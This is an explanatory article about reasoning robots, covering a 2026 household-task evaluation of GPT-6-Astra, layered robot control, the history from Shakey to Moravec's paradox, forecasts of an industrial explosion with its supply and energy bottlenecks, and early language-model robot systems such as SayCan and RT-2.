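# Reasoning robots: whether they would be a turning point, and how soon they might arrive

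## What is a reasoning robot?

A reasoning robot is a machine that can plan, check and revise its own actions on physical tasks that nobody specifically prepared it for. If asked to make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen, it would work out where the eggs are, cook one, and change its plan if the egg rolled off the counter.

Researchers have pursued reasoning robots since the 1960s, and factories have used much simpler robot arms for about as long. The subject became pressing in 2026, when general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, began to control robots directly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra on twelve standard robotics tests. Given recordings of successful attempts beforehand, the model matched or beat the best published result on most of the tests. People now argue about whether robots that reason would be a turning point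 for robotics and AI, and about how soon they might arrive. Both debates are easily confused because people use "reasoning robot" and "arrive" to mean quite different things.

"Reasoning" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness or understanding. The word "specifically" in the definition is harder to apply, because every robot needs some preparation. Its software must include the length of its arm and the position of its cameras, and its model will have learned about eggs and toasters from text and pictures. A robot that also needed fifty recordings of itself frying eggs in the same kitchen would fall outside the definition. Many cases lie in between. The GPT-6-Astra team describes its trials on physical robots as "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no demonstration of the task and no training on it, but for some of those robots a person had written down suitable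 places to grip the object. Robots can therefore fit the definition to different degrees, and it is worth asking what preparation came before any impressive trial.

### Breakfast before someone leaves

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a request much like "make breakfast before I leave", from a person who is leaving in fifteen minutes, to work out what a test of household robots should measure. The test takes place in a simulated one-bedroom apartment built for it.

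The resident hasn't said what counts as breakfast, so the robot has to decide that first. In the team's illustrative scoring, toast alone earns 0.5, toast with an egg 0.8, and toast, egg and coffee 1.0. To understand the request, the robot must also consider how long the food takes. The food keeps its full value for fifteen minutes, then loses value steadily until it is worth nothing after thirty. Egg on toast in ten minutes therefore scores higher than a full breakfast in an hour.

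Then it must find the food, using only its own cameras, and plan where to stand as well as the order of the steps. In one simulated run, GPT-6-Astra, controlling a wheeled two-armed robot, opened the refrigerator to get bacon and held the door with one arm. From where the robot stood, the open door kept its other arm from reaching the shelf. When it let go of the handle to reach in, the door swung shut. A person would have stepped to one side to reach the shelf without thinking about it.

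Noticing a failure in time is a separate ability. In another run, the model watched an egg through the robot's head camera and correctly chose to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, with the burner still on, and the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set. By then the egg had charred, and the robot could recover only by cooking another, if there was one. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, a roboticist who worked on robot models at DeepMind, points out that a robot can't always undo its mistakes the way a user can undo an edit in a word processor. If it knocks a cup off a table and can't retrieve it, the change is permanent.

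Finally, some duties go unstated, such as closing the refrigerator while cooking in someone else's home. The team calls the spoken request the Intent and these obligations the Duty. Its sample rules allow one minute to close the refrigerator, two to turn off an empty burner, and five to dry a wet floor. GPT-6-Astra did badly on these duties. While putting groceries away, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes as it carried fruit to the table. A check at the end of the run would have missed this because the door was closed by then. The team chose these runs as representative failures and describes them as few and qualitative, so they show kinds of mistakes but not how often they happen.

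### Machines that look similar

An industrial arm could fry eggs all day if someone bolted down the pan and delivered every egg to the same spot. A draft of the robotics vocabulary from ISO, the international standards body, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes. "Reprogrammable" is the important word because it means that a person changes the program when the task changes. According to Julian, this used to take a room full of PhDs writing software for a single problem, such as moving parts from one belt to another.

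With a remotely operated robot, a person supplies the reasoning. ISO (2021) classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", a mechanism that lacks some characteristics of a robot. On video, a remotely operated robot can look identical to one that reasons for itself, so companies take care to label their films. Some cases are mixed. Julian believes, without inside information, that when a driverless Waymo car can't find a way forward, it pulls over by itself and a person at a support centre then gives it high-level directions.

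Robots that dance or do backflips are easy to overrate. Most of them replay motions that engineers planned in advance, with limited feedback, and fail if an object shifts, according to *Introducing Helix 02*, published in January 2026 by Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots. Figure is selling a rival approach, but it is right to distinguish physical skill from reasoning. A robot that can't find an egg could still do a perfect backflip, because a backflip is a feat of balance.

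A chatbot, by contrast, can explain how to bake a perfect cake, as Julian puts it, but it has no arms and no live view of the kitchen. Engineers can supply both by connecting the model to a robot's cameras and commands, as the 2026 experiments did. Without that connection, a chatbot can write a correct recipe but never has to deal with physical problems such as a stuck refrigerator door.

### Three layers, three speeds

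A robot's *policy* is the function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Policies were once sets of hand-written rules and are now usually neural networks. Many learn from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a task done successfully. People often make these recordings by *teleoperation*, steering the robot remotely, which can also substitute for the robot's own control. A policy's commands often specify how to move the *end effector*, the gripper or hand at the end of the arm. "Move the gripper five centimetres left" is simpler than a list of angles for seven joints, and ordinary software can convert it into those angles.

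One policy rarely does everything, because different parts of the job run at different speeds. Many designs therefore split control into layers. Figure, for example, has published the speeds at which its robots' layers run.

| Layer | Its job | Updates per second | While making breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the request and the scene, chooses the next step | 7–9 | "Take an egg from the refrigerator" |
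| System 1 | Turns camera images and the current step into movements | 200 | Closing the fingers around the egg |
| System 0 | Keeps balance and drives the motors | 1,000 | Shifting weight as the arm reaches out |

The top two layers date from Figure's *Helix* (February 2025), a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. Layers that must run faster have to be smaller, so System 2 has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), System 1 has 80 million, and System 0, which Figure added in 2026, has ten million.

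System 2 passes its current aim to System 1 as a list of numbers rather than a sentence. System 1 keeps working from the latest list while System 2 prepares another, so the arm doesn't freeze in the meantime. System 1 always acts on slightly old guidance, so Figure trained it with the same delay it would have in use.

A large general-purpose model is far slower than Figure's System 2. In the eight seconds that GPT-6-Astra spent on the burner, a System 1 running at 200 updates a second would have issued 1,600 movement targets, and a System 0 at full speed would have issued 8,000 motor commands. How quickly a robot must respond determines where each computation can run. Julian notes that a walking robot may have ten milliseconds to place its foot, which is too little time to consult a distant server. Remote computing becomes feasible when the robot has about a second to decide. A model in a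 data centre can therefore choose the next step of a recipe, but the robot needs an onboard system to recover its balance when it trips.

Some robots lack one of the layers. An arm bolted to a table doesn't need a layer for balance. In one experiment, the GPT-6-Astra team connected the model directly to a humanoid's existing motor controllers, with no trained System 1 in between.

### From Shakey to Moravec's paradox

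The idea of a planner directing faster machinery goes back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. Its sensors were a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" feelers. The project's founding document, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), set the goal of solving "incompletely specified problems" in realistic environments, which is close to a definition of a reasoning robot.

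Shakey had five levels. The first was the vehicle with its radio links. The second consisted of simple commands such as ROLL and TILT, and the third of packaged skills such as PUSH and GO TO, which included some error correction. At the fourth level, a planner called STRIPS chained these skills together, and at the fifth, an executive program called PLANEX ran the plan and monitored its progress.

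STRIPS works on symbols. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The planner starts from the goal and looks for an action that would achieve it, then treats that action's unmet preconditions as new goals. To put an egg in the pan, the robot must first have the egg in its gripper, which requires an open refrigerator, which requires the robot to be standing in front of it. When all the remaining preconditions are already true, the planner has its sequence of actions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), who worked on the system, observed that people commonly think such robot tasks require little intelligence, but that planning and executing them can be quite complex.

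So Shakey could plan, check and, to some extent, revise, but it never faced an unfamiliar world. The researchers furnished its rooms with specially made blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white, lit the space so evenly that there were almost no shadows, and chose floor tiles with no visible markings. Nilsson also reprints their judgement that their first step towards a general computer vision capability was "very small indeed".

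Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to central planning in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He argued that a central planner needs a description of the world in symbols, and that the right description depends on the task. A robot needs to represent boxes and heights to reach some bananas, but needs different information to judge whether they are rotten. Brooks proposed that robots sense constantly and keep no central model, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date.

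The robot Allen shows how this worked. Its lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger at close range, and added up the pushes to get a direction. A second layer made the robot wander, choosing a new random heading about every ten seconds. A third steered it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action by itself, and the higher ones overrode or added to the output of the lower ones. Allen seemed from the outside to have goals, though no part of it held a plan. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical paper from 2020, quotes a later clarification in which Brooks allows for partial models of the world.

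Nobody has made breakfast with a robot like Allen, and it is hard to see how layered reflexes alone could turn a request that includes "before I leave" into egg on toast. But Brooks's objection to planners still applies. The egg burned in the 2026 example because the model chose an action that was right for the pan as it had been, and the pan had since changed.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known description of this difficulty. He wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is *Moravec's paradox*: tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster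 level, but that robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both superbly and without apparent effort, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. Critics reply that the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers chose to work on, and the robots of 2026 have reopened the question.

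Moravec also described a future "reasoning" generation of robots. Camera data was too plentiful and noisy for the reasoning programs of the day, so a simulator inside the robot would first reduce it to simple facts, such as that a knife is lying on a countertop. A reasoning program would then work from those facts.

### Four meanings of "arrive"

When someone predicts that reasoning robots will arrive by a certain year, they may have any of four events in mind.

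The earliest is *benchmark competence*, in which robots succeed on a fixed set of test tasks, often in simulation, by a stated criterion. On one set of tabletop tasks, GPT-6-Astra succeeded more than 97% of the time. Each attempt cost about a dollar in computing and took nearly an hour, which is far too long for a resident waiting for toast. The simulator also paused whenever the model was working.

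*Reliable work in unfamiliar places* means achieving the same success day after day, under time pressure, in homes and workplaces that the developers never saw. Long tasks make this difficult. In a company video, Figure's 2026 robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions. If each action independently succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not correct mistakes, it would finish the whole job only about 54% of the time. Checking and revising belong in the definition of a reasoning robot because a robot that notices and deals with mistakes, such as a dropped plate, can finish some jobs that it would otherwise fail.

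*Affordable work* means that a finished breakfast costs less than the alternatives, counting the robot's price, its computing, repairs, breakages and any human supervision. In the GPT-6-Astra team's trials on physical robots, an operator held an emergency stop throughout. A household that had to employ such an operator would gain little from the robot, because that person could make breakfast instead.

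*Wide use* means that a large share of the homes or businesses that could benefit from such robots have them. It depends on factories, repair networks, safety rules and people's willingness to live with the machines, so it can come years after the other three. Wide use alone is also weak evidence of reasoning. Robot vacuum cleaners are common in homes, for example, but they still get jammed by cables and need someone to free them.

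## Why might robots that reason be a turning point?

People who expect a turning point usually combine four claims. A robot that can reason doesn't need a new program for every task. Its makers can copy whatever it learns to every other robot. Robots can help build more robots, so their numbers compound. And AI would no longer depend on people for physical work, as it does today. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by expecting general-purpose robots to save a lot of money on programming but never to run a mine.

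Moravec anticipated parts of this argument with a scheme of four robot generations, each taking over something that a programmer had to do for its predecessors. He expected the first to have roughly the senses and motor skills of a reptile, and to do in the physical world what personal computers do with data. *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind* describes the later generations. The second has the brainpower of a mammal and learns by conditioning, so a robot that burned the eggs yesterday might choose a different branch of its program today. The third thinks like a small primate and rehearses a task in a model of the world before attempting it. The fourth is humanlike and reasons with abstractions drawn from that model. Moravec also gave dates for the generations, but the order could make sense even if the dates are wrong.

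### Fewer programs to write

Writing a robot program costs about the same whether the robot runs it once or a million times. If a team charges $100,000 to program an arm to place a part, and the arm places a million of them, the programming adds ten cents to the cost of each. A household that paid the same amount for a breakfast-making program and used it fifty times would spend $2,000 per breakfast on programming. Robots that need a program for each task therefore suit car plants much better than kitchens.

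Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that control has held robots back more than hardware has. He notes that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. But machines controlled by people have done skilled work for decades. Operators began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery and built underwater structures remotely.

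Models trained on language have begun to supply some of the missing control. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that if someone says "I'm thirsty", such a model infers that the person wants a drink and generates the steps for fetching one. Three years earlier, Parada said, engineers would have had to hard-code those steps. Chelsea Finn, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, expects that developing one system for many tasks will work better than developing a system that does one thing very well (WGBH, *Researchers are rushing to build AI-powered robots*, 2025).

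Brooks has long warned against inferring too much from a good demonstration. When a person does one task well, we can guess what else they can do. Brooks argued in 2023 that this habit misleads us about AI, whose competence can be very narrow. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave an example in a McKinsey interview, *The turning point for real-world robotics*. At a conference, she asked a humanoid robot to water a plant, which it did slowly and clumsily. She then asked it to water a friend. The robot agreed, picked up the can and was about to empty it over the friend's shoes.

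The robot applied "water" to a person without being programmed to. Applying a word to a new object is what generality means, but the robot didn't recognize why the request was absurd. A general-purpose robot may therefore replace the work of programming each task with the work of testing how it responds to unexpected requests. That is still worthwhile if one round of testing covers thousands of tasks, but not if every new home needs its own tests.

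Rus also doubts that a single machine will suit every job. A robot on wheels can't climb stairs however well it plans, and Rus expects specialised robots to do more and more work before humanoids do. Makers could still save on programming if the same reasoning software worked in a forklift, a kitchen arm and a humanoid.

### Copying what one robot learns

A person who learns to fry eggs can teach someone else, but the second person still has to practise. A robot's skill is partly stored in a file, so once one robot has a better version, its maker can send it to every identical robot in minutes. Figure's System 1, for example, has 80 million parameters, which would take up 160 megabytes at two bytes each.

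Gill Pratt, who ran the robotics challenge of DARPA, the American defence research agency, based a forecast on this kind of copying. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) compares robotics to the period about half a billion years ago when animal life diversified rapidly. He lists eight trends that were making robots easier to build, including cheaper computing, better batteries, faster wireless links and a larger internet. He adds two newer technologies. "Cloud robotics" lets robots share experience over a network, and "deep learning", the training of large neural networks, lets them apply that experience to situations they haven't met.

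Robots that share what they learn could improve faster as more of them are sold. If 10,000 robots each work for an hour, together they collect more than a year of experience, including rare events that one robot might never encounter. Training on that experience improves the model that all of them run. Better robots attract more buyers, which puts more robots to work collecting experience. Pratt says the result could be a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth".

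Copying skills from one robot to another has limits. Rus stresses how closely a robot's software depends on its body, so a skill learned with a two-fingered gripper may need a lot of work before a five-fingered hand can use it. Robots can also share only what their sensors record. Copying spreads faults as easily as skills, so an update that makes one robot leave the burner on may do the same to every robot that receives it. Makers can deal with some of these problems by standardising robot bodies and testing updates on a few machines first. Even with these precautions, robots keep their basic advantage over people, whose training has to start again with each new worker.

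This advantage is more limited for robots than for software. A company can copy a policy to a million robots at almost no cost, but someone has to build the robots first.

### The industrial explosion

Robots could do some of that building themselves. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe what might follow. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. They divide the process into three stages:

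- AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, and robot factories make copies of themselves, at first about once a year and then faster as designs improve.
- Nanotechnology, in which very small machines build materials and devices, brings the doubling time down to weeks or days.

The nanotechnology estimate is the least secure. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody works out how long an advanced AI would need to develop each technology and what resources that would take. However, one reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days and proposed robots made of living tissue.

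The yearly doubling has a firmer basis, because Binder (2026) used government statistics to calculate it separately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery. Binder uses the tables to calculate how fast all these industries together could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made.

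The mathematics goes back to John von Neumann. Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output. Making it uses up *Ax* in materials and wears out *Dx* of equipment. What remains can become new equipment. If *K* is the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, an economy growing at rate *g* must add *gKx* of equipment a year, so

*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gKx*.

Only one mix of industries achieves the highest steady growth. For a single industry, simple division gives the growth rate, *g*. If materials and wear take 50 cents of each dollar of output, and each dollar of yearly output needs 80 cents of equipment, then *g* is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ *g*, or about 1.1 years.

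Binder's full calculation includes the cost of the robots and their computing, construction delays, and a doubling of the equipment that mines need. If factories run at the rate they could manage in an emergency, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years. If they run every hour of every week, it doubles in nine months. In one illustration where people consume part of the output, as they surely would, these doubling times rise to 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

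Growth depends mostly on how quickly steel, machinery and factories can produce more of themselves, and the price of robots barely affects it. A robot that works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so at a price of $30,000 it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times what Binder assumes, the economy still doubles in just over two years with factories running at today's rates.

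These figures are based on the very demanding assumption that machines can do *all* the work of production. A robot that reliably makes breakfast in any kitchen would count as a reasoning robot, but it wouldn't set off an industrial explosion unless similar machines could also install turbines and repair chip factories.

Today's factories are far from having robots make robots on their own. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reports that UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, began production in September at a plant that can make 10,000 humanoids a year. The phrase "robots making robots" overstates the robots' current role, which is to assist with manufacturing, testing and storage (Kanchwala, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, 2026). People and ordinary machines still make the motors, steel and electricity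 that the plant depends on.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

If the number of robots kept doubling, it would take about 13.3 doublings to grow from 100,000 to one billion, a 10,000-fold increase.

| Number of robots | Doublings from 100,000 | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 100 million | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
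| 1 billion | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

So reaching a billion robots would take about 13 years if the number doubled every year, and 27 if it doubled every two years. For much of that time, the growth would be easy to miss. After five yearly doublings, the world would have 3.2 million robots, or roughly one for every 2,500 people, and half of the billion would arrive during the final doubling.

Steady doubling is only a rough guide to the early years, because existing factories and their human workers can also switch to making robots. Binder expects that if AI could do all human cognitive work, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The rest of the economy would respond more slowly. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double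 again.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* for the research group Epoch AI, are more cautious than Binder. They imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Much of the difference from Binder comes from their assumption that human engineers and factory workers do the work throughout. They mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after people have deployed many capable machines.

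### Gears, copper, power and permits

The humanoid part most likely to run short first is the precision *reducer*, a gear that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière count six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones in a fairly simple humanoid. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys reducers.

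In the worked example, the first three yearly doublings add 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 robots. The fourth adds 800,000, which is more than today's supply of reducers allows. Suppliers would have had more than three years to expand by then, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030. Suppliers can shorten any delay caused by reducers by spending more, since making them doesn't require the clean rooms and extreme precision of a chip factory.

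Calculations that group products into broad industries can miss a shortage of a single part. A lack of reducers can hold up a robot factory even when the figures for machinery as a whole look healthy. Readers of Binder's series raised the same worry about advanced chips, which have long and complicated supply chains. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's equipment to stop it growing, but acknowledged that he hadn't investigated them in detail and that a larger sector could contain a hidden bottleneck.

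Raw materials would become a problem more slowly. Declining ore quality matters most for copper. Mined ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages 0.5% today. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would push the poorest ore in use to 0.37%, and a tenfold increase would push it to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals instead of in separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors are somewhat bulkier. Mining is also only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs do little to slow the whole economy.

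Energy is a more serious constraint. A billion robots drawing a kilowatt each would use one terawatt, against about 18 that the world uses now, so the difficulty is building enough power supply to make everything else. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself. Today's electricity industry takes about a month, because fossil-fuel plants produce so much power for what they cost to build. In an economy that runs on electricity from present-day solar farms, the electricity industry takes nearly 19 months, and the shortest possible doubling time for the economy rises from about seven months to seventeen.

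Even that may be optimistic, because Binder accepted a reader's objection that reliable solar power needs far more than the four hours of battery storage he had assumed in Part 1. To solve the energy problem, he proposes building solar systems that last one year instead of twenty-five and use much less material. In theory, such a system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. But it needs solar cells that nobody yet makes at commercial scale, so we can infer little from it about the first few doublings.

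Governments could also slow the process, either deliberately or by continuing as they are. Eli Dourado, an economist, argues that the main bottlenecks in several large industries are regulatory, and that computers and the internet did little to remove them. His examples, summarised in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, include clinical trials, whose cost per patient has risen from $10,000 to $500,000, an increase that robot nurses would do little to reverse.

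Binder replies that restrictions would move the growth elsewhere. If one American state banned the robots, a neighbouring state would take the factories, and if the United States held back, China could gain a far larger industrial base. This is a persuasive reason to expect that some country would go ahead, but a weaker guide to when most people would notice. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error compared with the uncertainty over whether sufficiently capable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but those years matter a great deal to someone choosing a trade or planning a power station.

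Another objection is that there might be too little demand. A reader of the first part of the series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Consumers might not, but states in an arms race or companies competing for market share could keep investing long after households had all the goods they wanted. Binder finds that even an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

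### AI with its own hands

An AI model can design a bridge, but people have to build it. People also build the data centres the model runs on and replace the parts that fail. Moravec (2000) predicted that computers might automate most of our informational needs and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people. Capable robots would end this dependence on people for physical work. Binder considers this the decisive change because, until now, an economy could manufacture more machines but not more workers.

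One objection is that AI could get physical work done without robots. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs people, and a company could pay workers to follow a model's instructions long before it could buy a robot to do the same job. Robots would still increase how much physical work could be done, because the number of willing workers and the hours they will work are limited.

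Some physical tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in every twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to the remaining one, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs out of workers. This works if the remaining task is something like sorting parts, but much less well if it is repairing a machine that only a few hundred people understand, because a displaced lorry driver can't learn that in a month.

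AI would stop depending on human workers only when machines could do or replace every essential step. Production can grow enormously while people still do 5% of the work, but the economy would still depend on those people, who could go on strike. Full independence would probably come well after robots became common and profitable.

Binder thinks the political effects would be large. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over their rulers. Rulers who can live on oil revenue often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Binder doesn't regard this as inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. He worries about who would own and command the robots, even if the robots always obeyed.

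### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers argue that a machine can't become generally intelligent without a body. According to this *embodiment thesis*, people learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and a system that has only read the word lacks something that more reading won't provide. If the thesis is right, robots would be a turning point for AI itself, because progress towards general intelligence would eventually stall without them.

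Brooks's early robots reflected the idea that intelligence grows out of direct contact with the world. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec made a similar point about Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense as statements a computer could use. He expected Cyc to capture broad verbal knowledge but still lack visual, auditory and tactile understanding. In *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence*, Rus (2025) observed that AI models had largely stayed in the digital world and that even the most sophisticated struggled outside it.

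The results of 2026 count heavily against the strongest version of the thesis. GPT-6-Astra learned mostly without a body, yet it can judge where objects are and direct a robot arm to them, often as well as models built for the purpose. Binder's account of remote work suggests why. A system that could do every job people do at a computer would have to master mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. Those skills would be most of what it needed to operate a machine.

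A model may need experience of the physical world without having to collect all of it itself. The text, photographs and videos that train these models come from people, who do have bodies. Someone who writes that an egg needs a gentle grip, for example, has probably handled eggs. A model may be able to learn from such records, much as a reader can learn about Antarctica from explorers.

Text and video also leave out some kinds of experience. Rus gives the example of bumping into a refrigerator, which pushes back with a force that a video doesn't record. A model might learn where to put a gripper from text and video, but still need a body to learn how hard to squeeze.

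If the strong thesis were true, people would need good robots before they could build general AI. Binder expects the reverse, with general AI arriving first and making good robots soon afterwards. At least one robot maker apparently agrees. According to TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'*, the head of the Chinese company Unitree expects a breakthrough within one or two years, powered by OpenAI's GPT-7, a general-purpose model.

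### Will there be a "ChatGPT moment"?

*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that technologists have been predicting a turning point for robotics since language models took off in late 2022. Their favourite name for it is a "ChatGPT moment". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that this moment was just around the corner. *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics* (Goldman, 2026) notes that a year later he said only that it was "nearly here". Nvidia sells chips to robotics companies, so Huang has a financial interest in the moment coming soon.

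The phrase "ChatGPT moment" mixes up two events. ChatGPT showed the public that one program could handle a huge range of requests. It also reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to a column excerpted in OODA Loop's *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*. The columnist thinks robots will take much longer to have their "moment" if the word refers to that kind of adoption.

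The columnist is surely right about adoption, because people could use ChatGPT on phones and computers they already owned, whereas every new robot user needs a new machine. Factories need years to expand production, even in wartime when governments redirect whole industries. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling each year during the Second World War, and that the country took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. They estimated that factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. ChatGPT reached at least ten times that many users within two months.

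Gradualists also doubt that capability will arrive all at once. In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Candelon and Asséo (2026) expect AI in the physical world to spread task by task. Abhinav Gupta, a co-founder of the robotics company Skild AI, takes an intermediate position. He says in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) that the "GPT moment" is real but will arrive one deployment at a time. Skild already has hundreds of robots working in factories, so its customers can see a breakthrough that a family at home can't.

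Rus makes the fullest case for patience. Rus told McKinsey that getting a robot to do something once for a video is fairly easy, but getting it to do so reliably, with all the rare complications, is much harder. Better reasoning alone won't be enough, because bodies and software have to improve together. Robots need faster cameras, better fingers and skin that can feel. In Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), recorded in May, Rus called humanoids exciting but not ready for prime time.

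Rus still expects a transformation. Computers were once large, expensive machines for experts, and now almost everyone carries one. Rus hopes for a similar change in physical work, brought about by many kinds of machine instead of one universal humanoid. That would also be a turning point, though people living through it might find it hard to date.

Rus's experience suggests that progress in robotics needn't be smooth. When Rus was a student, robots measured distance with sonar, which was so imprecise that none of the navigation algorithms worked. When laser scanners arrived, the same algorithms began to work. If reasoning has been the missing part, as the laser scanner once was, many robots could improve quickly once they have it. Rus thinks that hands and touch sensors are also still missing, at least for handling objects.

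## How do neural networks trained on robot data control robots?

Most neural networks that control robots learned by imitating demonstrations. Each recorded demonstration pairs readings from the robot's cameras and joints with the movement that a human operator made next. After enough examples, the network produces similar movements in similar scenes. Scenes unlike any in the recordings are harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which announced a model for cleaning unfamiliar homes, describes handling such scenes as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

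Engineers began by using language models only to decide what a robot should do next, and left the movements to separate networks.

### SayCan chooses from a list

By 2022 a language model could list the steps for cleaning up a spill, but it had no information about which steps a particular robot could carry out from its current position. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) presented SayCan, a Google system that supplied this information. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and a trained policy for each. The language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step. Another network, the *value function*, used the camera image to estimate how likely each skill was to succeed at that moment. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest product.

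Suppose someone asks for an egg and the refrigerator is closed. The language model might give "pick up the egg" a score of 0.6 and "open the refrigerator" 0.3. But the robot has perhaps a 5% chance of picking up an egg it can't reach, and an 80% chance of opening the door. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.03 for the egg and 0.24 for the door, so the robot opens the refrigerator. SayCan then adds that step to the text and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" gets the highest score.

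The value functions replace the preconditions that Shakey's programmers wrote by hand, and they give a probability instead of a yes or no. Of 101 instructions tested in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% and completed 74%. A better language model improved the robot's performance with no change to its skills, so roboticists could expect to benefit from AI research outside robotics. But the language model received no images of the kitchen, and the robot could use only the skills on its list, so it couldn't have cracked an egg unless someone had first trained a skill for that.

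### RT-2 writes movements as text

*RT-2* (2023), also from Google, removed the list. It started with vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, and trained them to produce robot movements the same way they produce words.

An arm movement can be described with eight numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far it opens, and one to signal that the task is over. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous number into 256 numbered intervals and uses the interval's number in place of the exact value. If the gripper can move at most five centimetres left or right in one command, each interval covers about 0.4 millimetres. The model only has to produce a short string of whole numbers, which ordinary software turns back into a movement.

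The robot data consisted of about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots collected over 17 months. During training, the team mixed the demonstrations with the web images and text the models had first learned from, so that the models would keep their general knowledge. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time. Its predecessor, RT-1, which had no large vision-language model, succeeded 32% of the time.

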